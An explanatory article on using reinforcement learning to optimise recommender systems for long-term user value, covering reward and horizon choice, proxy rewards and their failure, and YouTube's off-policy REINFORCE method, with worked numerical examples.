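# Reinforcement learning for long-term user value in recommender systems

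## How recommenders work and what reinforcement learning adds

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalog too large to browse. The items might be videos on YouTube, posts on Instagram or X, or songs on a streaming service. Most systems rank items by predicting the user's immediate response, such as a click, a like or minutes of viewing. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Since about 2018, several large platforms have used it to credit a recommendation with what the user does afterwards, such as watching another video or opening the app again the next day.

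Reinforcement learning is attractive for recommenders because it can account for users' later behavior, and people don't judge a service by a single click. However, a recommender rewarded for how users behave later may also increase its reward by changing what those users want.

### From catalog to screen

No platform can run its best model on every item at every visit, so engineers narrow the choices in stages. Google's online course on recommendation divides the process into candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. On YouTube, candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and a more precise model then chooses the ten or so that fit on a screen.

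Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes one such funnel in detail. Explore is the page where Instagram users discover new posts. In the retrieval stage, several sources each nominate hundreds of posts. Some sources are simple rules, such as choosing trending posts, and one is a "two-tower" model. In this model, one neural network turns the user's data into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each post. Training brings the two embeddings close together where the user engaged with the post. Because a post's embedding does not depend on the user, Meta can compute it in advance, and a visit then requires only a fast search for the posts whose embeddings are nearest to the user's. However, a two-tower model cannot use features that describe the user and the post jointly, which are usually the most informative.

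Ranking follows in two passes. A light model scores thousands of candidates and passes the best 100 to a heavy model, which can use the joint features. The light model is trained to predict whether the heavy model would rank a post among its top results, so the heavy model's objective also affects which posts reach it. The heavy model predicts the probability of each kind of response. A post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for unwelcome responses such as a request to see less of something.

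Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a like 5 and a request to see less −10. A post with a 20% chance of a click, a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a request to see less scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Engineers tune the weights. If they raise the weight on likes, posts with a high chance of a like move up the list.

Last come rules that remove harmful posts or keep one author from appearing twice in a row.

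The code that X (2026) released in May 2026 for its For You feed follows the same design. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, predicts fifteen user responses for each post, from likes and replies to mutes and reports, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the post's final score. All fifteen are responses to the post on the screen or to its author. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) notes that, beyond the main feed, machine learning also ranks the comments under a post and determines which notifications count as important.

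### What a ranking model learns, and what it misses

A click model is trained on a log of impressions, each an item shown to a user. An impression is labeled 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and training adjusts the model to fit its predicted click probabilities to the labels as closely as possible.

Covington (2016) and his colleagues at Google modified this procedure so that YouTube's ranking model would predict minutes instead of clicks. As the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains, they weighted each clicked impression in proportion to the time the user watched and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1. Suppose 100 people see a video and 5 click, each watching for 4 minutes. The clicked impressions weigh 20 in total and the unclicked ones 95. The model learns odds of 20/95, about 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes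 per impression. The approximation is good as long as clicks are rare.

Google's engineers switched from click rate to watch time because ranking by click rate tends to promote deceptive videos that viewers abandon, as they explain in a passage quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Watch time is harder to raise by deception, but the model still counts only the minutes spent on the clicked video. Some invented figures show what this leaves out.

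A recommender has one slot to fill and two videos to choose from. Video A has a misleading title and video B an honest one. A user who ignores the recommendation watches 10 more minutes of other things. A user who clicks on A watches it for 4 minutes, feels cheated, and leaves after 5 more minutes elsewhere on the site. A user who clicks on B watches it for 5 minutes and stays for another 12 minutes.

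| Per impression | Misleading video A | Honest video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 20% |
| Minutes on this video | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Minutes in the rest of the session | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4 |
| Whole session | 9.7 | 11.4 |

The click model and the watch-time model both pick A, although B would bring 1.7 more minutes over the session. More data would not help either model, because their predictions are already correct. Both are myopic recommenders, meaning that they are trained only on the immediate response.

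Engineers can compensate to some degree by tuning the weights in the formula. Meta does this through live experiments against a chosen goal metric, a process that sometimes takes more than a month, and the metric could well be one that changes slowly. But the weights only determine how much each immediate response counts relative to the others. They can't account for video A's tendency to end sessions unless one of those responses happens to indicate it.

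Designers of recommender systems wanted to look beyond the next click before they began using reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web (2012), YouTube announced in August 2012 that it would favor videos people spent time on over those that drew clicks. In its post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said it wanted people to spend time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Reinforcement learning offers a way to state such an aim precisely and train a model on it.

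### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action the system takes now. The music feed in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) provides a concrete example of each part of this process.

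| Part | Symbol | Meaning | In the music feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | s | What the system has on record about the user now | The user's history up to this step |
| Action | a | The recommendation | One track from the catalog |
| Reward | r(s, a) | The score for one recommendation | 1 for a like, plus a tenth of the fraction of the track played |
| Transition | P(s, a, s′) | The probability that state s′ follows | The track and the user's feedback join the history |
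| Discount factor | γ | The number, from 0 to 1, that multiplies each further step's reward | 0.9 |

A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives each item a probability of being the recommendation in state s. The return is the sum of rewards from one recommendation onward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the recommender is myopic again. In the two-video example, if the rest of the session counts as a single reward one step later, A is worth 1.2 + 8.5γ and B, the honest video, is worth 1.0 + 10.4γ. B is worth more once γ exceeds about 0.11, so even a modest weight on future rewards changes the choice.

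The horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards count, depends on both the discount factor γ and where the sequence ends. Matveev and colleagues end the sequence when a run of consecutive recommended tracks ends, so a listener's return the next morning adds nothing to the score, however close γ is to 1. Besides setting how much future rewards count, γ can reduce noise in the training signal, which is why Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) use it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*.

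The definition of an action also varies. Many services show several items at once, so *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole set, or "slate", as the action. This greatly increases the number of possible actions, since even a catalog of 1,000 items allows roughly 2.6 × 10²³ different slates of ten.

### Prediction, bandits and many steps

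The ranking models described above are trained with supervised learning to predict recorded responses, and a separate rule sorts the items by those predictions. The training does not account for the consequences of showing one item instead of another.

A contextual bandit picks an item for a given user and observes the reward for that item alone, so it has to balance showing items that have done well against trying items it has rarely shown. Matveev and colleagues define it as a decision process with a horizon of one step, in which the system's actions do not affect the situation it faces next. A bandit with minutes on the clicked video as its reward would settle on video A, just as the watch-time model does.

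Full reinforcement learning drops that independence assumption. A recommendation changes the state, and later rewards depend on that state, so the return includes the later losses caused by recommending video A.

Using reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a recommender optimizes long-term value, because an engineer can run the algorithm on a reward that covers only one step. Matveev and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning in two recent systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, aligns the recommender with an existing ranking model and does not optimize long-term reward. Conversely, YouTube was aiming for longer sessions in 2012 without reinforcement learning. Anyone assessing a system therefore has to check both which algorithm trains it and what time horizon it optimizes over.

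### Why platforms learn from logs

A chess program can learn by playing against itself millions of times without harming anyone, but a recommender has no equivalent. Chen and colleagues, who worked on YouTube, judged that user behavior was too complex to simulate realistically, so they could observe rewards only by making recommendations to real users. Unrestricted trial and error would show many people many poor videos, and some of those people would stop using the site.

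The size of the catalog makes recommendation even harder. YouTube's system chose among millions of videos. Someone who sees 100 recommendations a day for a year has seen 36,500 items, less than 0.4% of a catalog of ten million, and will have liked or rated only a small fraction of those. New items constantly arrive with no feedback, and users' interests change while the system collects data.

Engineering constraints also meant that the policy Chen and colleagues were training was never quite the one that had produced their data. They received the data in batches covering several hours and updated the model many times before each release. Much of the data came from other recommenders on the site, including some the team did not control.

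Platforms therefore rely on off-policy learning, which means training a new policy on data from an earlier policy, or mixture of policies, called the behavior policy. The logs of past recommendations are plentiful, and using them requires no further experiments on users, but they contain responses only to the items the behavior policy showed. If it always chose video A, the platform cannot learn how a session goes after video B, however many logs it has. Deliberately adding some variety to what users see helps fill these gaps, and Chen and colleagues found such exploratory data valuable in their experiments.

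### Behavior, preferences and the system's estimate

A recommender system logs a user's behavior, such as clicks, minutes spent, likes and return visits. It has no access to the user's preferences, meaning what the user wants, so it works with an estimate of them, a set of numbers computed from the behavior. Behavior, preferences and estimated preferences are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute about long-term recommendation depends on distinguishing them.

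Users' behavior can differ from their preferences for ordinary reasons. Items lower on the screen get fewer clicks because of their position, and Google's *Scoring*, a lesson in the same online course, tells engineers to correct for this bias. People can watch longer videos for more minutes, so a model trained on raw minutes may favor those videos too much, according to *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026). In another passage that The Morning Paper quotes, Google's engineers acknowledged in 2016 that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction".

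One remedy is to survey viewers, as YouTube does. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only when the viewer rates the video four or five stars out of five. Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. This probably estimates value better than clicks alone, since it starts from what people say they valued, but for most viewers it is still an estimate. YouTube's help pages name long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal of the recommendation system, but training can only use measurements and predictions as stand-ins for it.

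Suppose a user's feed fills up with chess videos over a month, and the user watches them. The user may always have liked chess, in which case only the system's estimate of their preferences changed. The system may instead have offered little else, in which case only the user's behavior changed. Or the user may have developed a real interest in chess during the month, which would be a preference shift, a change in what the user wants. The logs could look much the same in all three cases.

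The decision process also does not distinguish between the causes of a change in the user's state. In practice, the state is a summary of the user's history, which Ie and colleagues describe as a way to capture some of the user's hidden condition, and the transition covers every way that summary can change. The return adds up the minutes regardless of what produced them.

### The shift in outline

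In 2018 engineers at Facebook described several uses of reinforcement learning there. Ie and colleagues contrast these with earlier attempts, which were limited to hundreds of items and a few thousand users. In 2019 Chen and colleagues and Ie and colleagues reported live experiments on YouTube. In 2023 researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, published a method that trains on how soon users return to the app. In 2025 developers began using reinforcement learning to train generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec, which produce the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

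## Choosing the reward and the horizon

Before training a recommender for long-term value, a builder has to decide which user responses count as value and how long after a recommendation they still count. The learning algorithm takes both decisions as given. In the two-video example, the honest video scored higher only because the reward was minutes watched and the horizon extended to the end of the session.

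### What to count

Watch time is available for everything a user plays, but it is an imperfect guide to how the user felt. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined more than two million interactions that users of a large commercial platform had rated in a survey. Users who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But ratings differed widely even among items finished to the same degree, and a reward that counts only completion treats those items alike.

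Session depth covers what the user does later in the same visit. On Pinterest, users open images called Pins and save them to personal boards. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, estimated how many further feed views to expect after each kind of action. The figure was 4.45 for a user who was only on the home feed and 7.80 for one who had just opened and saved a Pin. A reward for session depth would penalize the misleading video A, which ended sessions early. However, it would also reward long sessions in which people can't find what they came for or keep scrolling longer than they meant to.

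Counting return visits extends the reward beyond the session. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), myopic methods treat each visit as independent, so they give a recommendation no credit for its effect on later visits. If the algorithm treats all of a user's visits as one sequence, it can accept a loss today for more loyalty later. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, take more frequent visits as the sign of a better experience. This assumption will sometimes be wrong. According to *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

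Surveys come closest to measuring what the builder cares about, but few people answer them. On the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, the response rate was only about 2%, and one in thousands of interactions had a rating. Most ratings were high, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of answers they rarely receive. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) lists this among several remedies. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Surveys Without Questions*, add that a rating captures only one point in time, and that a rating of a whole visit is hard to trace to any one interaction.

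A save that the user later revisits is a more deliberate signal than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of saved Pins that users reopened within a week was about 9% of the number saved in a day. The signal disfavors Pins about crafts, parenting and health, which users often saved but seldom reopened. A low revisit rate need not mean low value, because someone may save an exercise plan and then follow it from memory. Highly active users also save more, so they supply a disproportionate share of the training labels.

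### How far ahead to count

The discount factor γ gives a rough measure of how far ahead a recommender looks. If every step earned a reward of 1, the return would be 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, in steps. Its length in hours or days depends on the time between steps.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Short-video app, 30 seconds per step | Film service, one film per evening |
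|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 5 minutes | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 50 minutes | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 8.3 hours | 2.7 years |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and later steps carry the rest. The end of the sequence can also cut the horizon short, as in the music feed.

The first problem with setting γ very close to 1 and letting sequences run for months is that the return becomes noisy. If rewards at different steps vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward, or about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. The amount of data needed to estimate an average grows in proportion to the variance. Detecting an advantage of the same size therefore takes almost ten times as many sequences with a horizon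 of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) as with one of 10 (γ = 0.9).

The second problem is delay. Wang and colleagues at Google followed occasional users of a very large platform who became frequent users, a change that took a median of 14 weeks. The YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 trained on new interactions within 24 hours. If training had to wait 14 weeks for the outcome of each recommendation, the data would reflect an old catalog and interests that users may since have dropped.

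The third is credit assignment, which means working out which recommendations contributed to an outcome. A user who watches 50 videos a day for 14 weeks watches 4,900 videos, and the log records one outcome for all of them. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Srinath and colleagues, 2022) points out that this outcome also depends on everything else the user did on the service. It depends on the user's life outside the service too, such as an exam or a new job. The outcome is rare as well. In the Google study, about 2.3% of 2 million occasional users had become frequent users after five months.

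### The horizons that published systems state

Chen and colleagues aimed to maximize each user's "long term satisfaction" with YouTube. Their system added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so the total for a video recommended at 8 a.m. did not include anything the user watched the next day. Their live experiments do not show the effect of this horizon, because the old and new models in each comparison used the same reward.

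Other companies have published less about their horizons. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), for example, explains that Netflix gives more weight to viewing that tends to precede good long-term outcomes, but it does not give a time span. The table lists the time span over which each system credits a recommendation. Pinterest has two rows for 2026 because its rewards use different time spans.

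| System | Year | Reward | Reinforcement learning? | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | 2019 | User activity after a click; zero for videos not clicked | Yes | 4–10 hours |
| Large platform, unnamed (Christakopoulou and colleagues) | 2021 | Engagement combined with predicted satisfaction | Yes | None stated |
| Large platform, unnamed (Wang and colleagues, Google) | 2022 | Existing reward, increased for signs of future visits | Yes | None stated |
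| Pinterest, revisited saves (Jiang and colleagues) | 2025 | A save that the user comes back to | No | Up to 6 days after the save |
| Pinterest, deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues, Pinterest) | 2026 | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | No | To the end of the session |
| Pinterest, new interests (Wang and colleagues, Pinterest) | 2026 | Engagement with a Pin unlike the user's known interests | No | Immediate response only |
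| Netflix (Li and colleagues) | 2026 | Engagement weighted by its link to long-term outcomes | No | None stated |

Of the three systems here that use reinforcement learning, only YouTube's has a stated time span, and it is less than half a day. Pinterest's 2025 system, a supervised model, has the longest stated span. It predicts the probability that a user will save a Pin and come back to it, and adds this prediction to the weighted sum that ranks Pins.

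A system with a short horizon can still serve a long-term aim if its reward predicts an outcome months away. Pinterest's reward for new interests, for example, counts only the immediate response, but its designers chose it because they believe that people who find new uses for Pinterest stay longer. The long-term benefit of such a system depends on whether the reward does predict the later outcome, so an auditor needs to examine the evidence for that link as well as the discount factor.

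### Finding a proxy for a distant outcome

A proxy reward is a quickly observed signal that a builder uses in place of a slow outcome. Wang and colleagues at Google show how to find one.

The researchers first defined the outcome as whether someone who visited on only a few days per fortnight had become a frequent visitor by the end of 20 weeks of logs. They then listed early behaviors that might predict this change, including the variety of topics a user consumed, how often the user repeated or finished an item, and how soon the user returned to the home page.

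Next they checked the relation with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They used behavior in the first four weeks to predict who would be a frequent visitor at the end. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen user who became a frequent visitor above one who did not, was 0.69. Guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers divided users by how much they had consumed at the start, the AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, so part of the original accuracy probably came from how active people already were. Variety of topics and quick returns to the home page remained among the strongest predictors in most groups.

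The last step was to put these behaviors into the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender. For variety, the researchers measured the entropy D of the user's topics over two weeks, a number that rises as consumption spreads more evenly over more topics. They then multiplied the existing reward by

exp[5 × (D with the new item − D without it)].

Suppose a user has watched five cooking videos and five football videos, each with a single topic. A first video about astronomy raises D from 0.69 to 0.93, which multiplies its reward by about 3.3. A sixth cooking video lowers D slightly, which cuts its reward by 2%. An item's reward became 11 times as large if the user returned to the home page within a set time and then had a high-quality interaction there.

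Wang and colleagues argue that a behavior which predicts the outcome in many different groups of users is more likely to cause it. This is weak evidence of causation, because in every group, people with more free time may both explore more topics and visit more often later. A live experiment is a much better check because it randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. In such experiments, both rewards increased measures of how often people visited. The increase from the home-page reward came mainly from people who had visited rarely. For the variety reward, the measure of long-term visits was a proxy.

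Netflix has automated part of this process. According to Li and colleagues, separate reward models learn from historical data how strongly each kind of short-term event correlates with long-term outcomes. They give higher values to viewing that leads members to return, explore more of the catalog or keep watching over time. Netflix then weights each training example in proportion to its value. In the published test, which covered about 10% of traffic for four weeks, a new ranking model raised Netflix's main metric by 0.006% over the old one. The test compared whole models, so it did not measure how much the proxy rewards contributed.

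### Pinterest's two studies

Jiang and colleagues at Pinterest first observed that people who soon went back to a saved Pin were active on more days over the following month. They acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since people who are more active anyway tend to come back sooner. They mainly predicted taps on a saved Pin within the following week, because a tap is more deliberate than scrolling past the Pin. For the day of the save, they also counted scrolling past it, which gave them more data.

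The experiment ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, on the page that shows Pins related to the one a user has opened, with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18% per user, and the active-user measure rose by 0.10%. The second result matters more because the model was not trained on it. Total time spent rose by 0.39% per user, while the number of people spending time on Pinterest hardly changed, so the extra time came from existing users.

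Wang and colleagues at Pinterest searched more broadly in 2026. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behavior on a single day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people became that active. The researchers built roughly a thousand candidate signals from 174 basic measurements, and a random forest scored between 0.65 and 0.70.

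They also found that several apparently good signals were misleading. People who see more Pins click more, so a high click count may only reflect a long visit. The researchers therefore divided each count by the number of Pins shown and compared the result with the user's own recent average. For example, someone who normally sees 100 Pins and clicks 8, but today sees 200 and clicks 10, has clicked more, but their click rate has fallen from 8% to 5%. After this correction, clicks and light browsing across many categories were associated with less engagement later, while saves and deeper exploration still predicted more.

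The team built three kinds of reward from these findings. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that come later in the session, discounted further with each step. The second penalizes Pins that a user opens and closes almost at once. The third favors Pins unlike any of the user's known interests. In the results below, a "successful session" has at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search. The 2026 home-feed tests each covered 1.5% of traffic and typically ran for three to four weeks.

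| Proxy reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisited saves (2025) | Not reported | +0.39% | +0.10% |
| Deeper sessions, downloads and screenshots (2026) | +0.36% | +0.10% | About +0.1% weekly |
| Penalty for quickly closed Pins, revised version (2026) | +0.16% | +0.35% | Positive trend |
| New interests (2026) | +0.1% | +0.15% | Not reported |

These are the company's own figures. They suggest that a carefully chosen proxy can raise return visits slightly, at least over a month or two, but they don't show whether the people who came back were glad they did.

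### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues, all at Google, tried to include users' own judgment in the reward. They built on the type of recommender that Chen and colleagues developed for YouTube, but they do not name the platform where they tested theirs. They used a reward model to predict missing survey answers, as YouTube does for valued watchtime. The model estimates the probability that a user would rate an item four or five out of five, based on the user's history, the item and the time spent on it.

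The recommender and the reward model share most of their network, so the reward model can draw on the much larger record of behavior as well as the small set of survey answers. The researchers first trained the recommender on engagement alone and added the reward model's predictions once they were reliable, so that a poor reward model would not mislead the recommender. They also gave low ratings more weight in training, because otherwise the reward model could have done well by predicting that everyone was satisfied with everything.

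The simplest way to use the predicted probability of satisfaction is to multiply engagement by it. A viewing worth 10 points then counts for 9 if the probability is 0.9, and for 7 if it is 0.7. In live tests, this reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule, which multiplied only when the probability was above 0.75 and otherwise counted the engagement as zero, worked better. Under that rule, the viewing with a probability of 0.7 counted for 0 points instead of 7.

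For more than a month, the researchers compared this reward with one based on engagement alone. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures use satisfaction predicted by a different model from the one that supplied the reward, so the recommender could not have improved them merely by exploiting errors specific to its own reward model. Actual survey answers also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer ratings of one or two stars. Likes rose and dislikes fell, although neither was used to train the reward model.

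This is good evidence that the reward captured satisfaction better than engagement alone did. It is weaker evidence for people who never answer surveys, because both models learn from those who do. The survey also asks about something the user consumed recently, so a better answer does not show that the user will value the time spent when looking back months later.

### How a proxy fails

A proxy that predicts an outcome well can stop doing so once a recommender optimizes the proxy. Suppose half of a service's users come back the next day, and 60% of them are still active three months later, compared with 20% of the others, so 40% of all users remain active. The builder rewards next-day returns, and the recommender learns to show videos that end on a cliffhanger. The share of users who come back the next day rises from 50% to 60%. If the 60% and 20% rates still held for the two groups, 44%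 of all users would be active after three months. But the additional people came back only to see the ending. If they are no more attached to the service than before, they still have a 20% chance of staying, and the share of all users who remain active is still 40%.

The original correlation existed because people who liked the service tended to return quickly. The recommender produced quick returns without making people like the service more. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Stronger optimization makes the problem worse because the recommender then selects the items that raise the proxy most, whether or not they improve the outcome.

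Researchers who use early measurements to estimate late effects often assume that a change affects the late outcome only through the early measurement. Cliffhangers violate this assumption if they also annoy people, because the annoyance reduces later visits but isn't captured in the next-day count. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, which draws on two WeChat experiments with more than a million users each, uses a more flexible method that also accounts for which version of the service a user received. This method still depends on assumptions about how short-term measurements relate to long-term effects.

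Pinterest's penalty for quickly closed Pins shows a proxy failing in practice. The first version penalized any Pin that a user closed within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, so a short test confined to that page would have counted as a success. Wang and colleagues kept measuring and found that engagement and retention were falling among non-core users. The one-second cutoff suited core users but was too long for the others, who often did something useful after a shorter look. The new ranking had also drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The team lowered the cutoff to half a second for non-core users, and a month-long test then showed positive trends in both groups.

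A proxy can also fail when a builder moves it to another service or keeps it for too long. Topic variety was one of Google's two best predictors, but on Pinterest, light browsing across many categories predicted the opposite. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest warn that a fixed proxy can become outdated as users' interests change. Builders therefore need to keep comparing the proxy with the outcome after launch, both on average and for different kinds of users.

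A proxy that keeps predicting return visits may still not serve users well, because return visits are only a stand-in for value. In *Long Term User Value* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, proposes also using outside surveys that ask people whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control over their use. If a recommender raises both retention and regret, it is bringing people back without giving them what they want in the long run.

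## Training a policy from logged data: YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

After a builder chooses a reward and a horizon, the recommender must use records of what earlier recommenders showed to learn which recommendations earn a high return. The YouTube system that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 is the best-known example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result in an already sophisticated production system.

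The policy only partly determined which videos people saw. It was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model scored their combined shortlists before YouTube showed recommendations on its home page or beside a playing video.

### From a user's history to a probability

The model represents a user's state as a list of numbers, s. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, updates this list after each video the user watches. The model also learns a list of numbers, v, for every video. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the video's score, s·v. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

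π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ / T) / Σ_b exp(s·v_b / T)

The sum runs over every video b in the catalog. T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With only two videos, scored 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 62% at a temperature of 2.

Summing millions of terms at every training step would take too long, so the model estimates the sum from a sample of videos. When a user arrives, a fast search finds the highest-scoring videos, much as in Instagram's two-tower model.

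### The REINFORCE formula

Chen and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In the simplest case, the policy makes a single choice. If it recommends video a with probability π(a), and the return is then R(a), the expected return is J = Σ π(a)R(a). Training requires the gradient of J, the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases J fastest. That gradient is Σ R(a)∇π(a).

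The platform can't compute this sum directly, because it would need to know the return of every video it could have shown. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π∇log π, turns the sum into Σ π(a)R(a)∇log π(a). This is an average over the videos that the policy itself recommends, so the platform can estimate it by making recommendations and recording what follows. For a sequence of recommendations, the formula becomes

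∇J = E[ Rₜ · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where E means the average over the situations and recommendations that occur under π, and Rₜ is the discounted return from step t onward.

The update makes each recommendation with a positive return more probable, in proportion to that return. Suppose the policy recommends a video to which it gave a probability of 20%, and the return is 10. The update raises that video's score by 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 units and lowers the score of another video with a probability of 30% by 10 × 0.3 = 3 units. A mediocre video's score also rises whenever the policy recommends it. But the scores of better videos rise more when they are recommended, and on average the score of any video with a below-average return falls.

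A video that the user doesn't click earns a reward of zero, and Chen and colleagues left such videos out of the update. The system therefore gives no credit for what people watch after ignoring a recommendation. In the two-video example, the misleading video A would be worth 1.2 + 1.5γ and the honest video B 1.0 + 2.4γ, so B overtakes A only when γ exceeds about 0.22, compared with 0.11 when the whole session counts. A longer horizon still favors B, but leaving out unclicked videos retains some bias toward videos that attract clicks.

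The main alternative was to learn to predict each recommendation's return and choose the videos with the highest predictions. Chen and colleagues avoided such methods because they can become unstable when a neural network makes the predictions. Ie and colleagues used this approach in SlateQ.

### Why the logs mislead

The REINFORCE formula averages over recommendations made by the new policy, but the logs contain the behavior policy's choices. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of ten items in which no recommendation affects later ones. Item i earns a reward of i, but the behavior policy favors low-reward items. It recommends item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10.

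If training applies the formula to these logs without correction, the total upward push on an item's probability depends on its reward times how often it appears in them. Training converges when each item's probability is proportional to i(11 − i). These ten products sum to 220, so item 10 gets a probability of 10/220, or about 4.5%.

| Item | Reward | Share of the logs | Probability after uncorrected training | Probability after corrected training |
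|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Average reward, all ten items | | 4.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

Item 10, the best item, ends up only as probable as the worst, because its higher reward exactly offsets its rarity in the logs. The average reward rises from 4 to 5.5, which is no better than choosing among the ten items at random. More logs from the same behavior policy would not help. If each new policy collected the data for the next one, the bias would fade, but item 10 would not become the most probable item until the seventh round.

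The remedy is to weight each logged example by the ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s), called the importance weight, where π is the new policy and β is the behavior policy. If the new policy would recommend an item 10% of the time and the old one recommended it 2% of the time, each appearance in the logs counts five times. The item makes up a share β of the logs and each appearance counts π/β times, so its total weight is π, as if the new policy had collected the data.

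With these weights, training in the simulation converges on item 10 regardless of how the behavior policy skewed the logs. The weights require that the new policy recommend an item only if the behavior policy had some chance of recommending it. *Practical Counterfactual Policy Learning for Top-K Recommendations* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2022) states this requirement formally.

### Correcting one step instead of many

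On YouTube, unlike in the simulation, the return from a video also depends on later recommendations, which the old recommenders also chose. An exact correction would adjust for how often each policy leads users into a given state and multiply the weight for the first recommendation by the weights for all the later ones. That product can easily become very large or very small. Ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten of one half to about 0.001, so a few logged sequences would dominate the average.

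Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the first weight:

∇J ≈ average over the logs of [ π(aₜ|sₜ)/β(aₜ|sₜ) ] · Rₜ · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

This estimate is much less noisy, but it is biased because it measures the return from a video if the new policy recommended it and the old recommenders chose everything afterwards. Suppose the first lecture in a series is worth recommending only if the second one follows. If the old recommenders rarely suggested the second lecture, the logs show a poor return for the first, and the new policy learns to avoid it, even if it would have recommended the second one next. The shortcut can therefore undervalue plans that need several recommendations in a row, and these plans are one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning instead of a bandit.

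Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the error has an upper limit that grows with the difference between the two policies, so a small error is guaranteed only when the policies are similar. Some reinforcement-learning methods keep them similar by restricting each update, but Chen and colleagues considered such methods unsuitable for recommendation because catalogs and user behavior change so quickly that the policy has to change a lot.

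### Estimating the behavior policy

To calculate the weights, the team needed the probability that the old recommenders would show each video. They couldn't log these probabilities directly because they didn't control many of those recommenders. In addition, some recommenders always made the same choice in the same situation, so their probabilities would have been 0 or 1, and weighting with those values makes poor use of the data.

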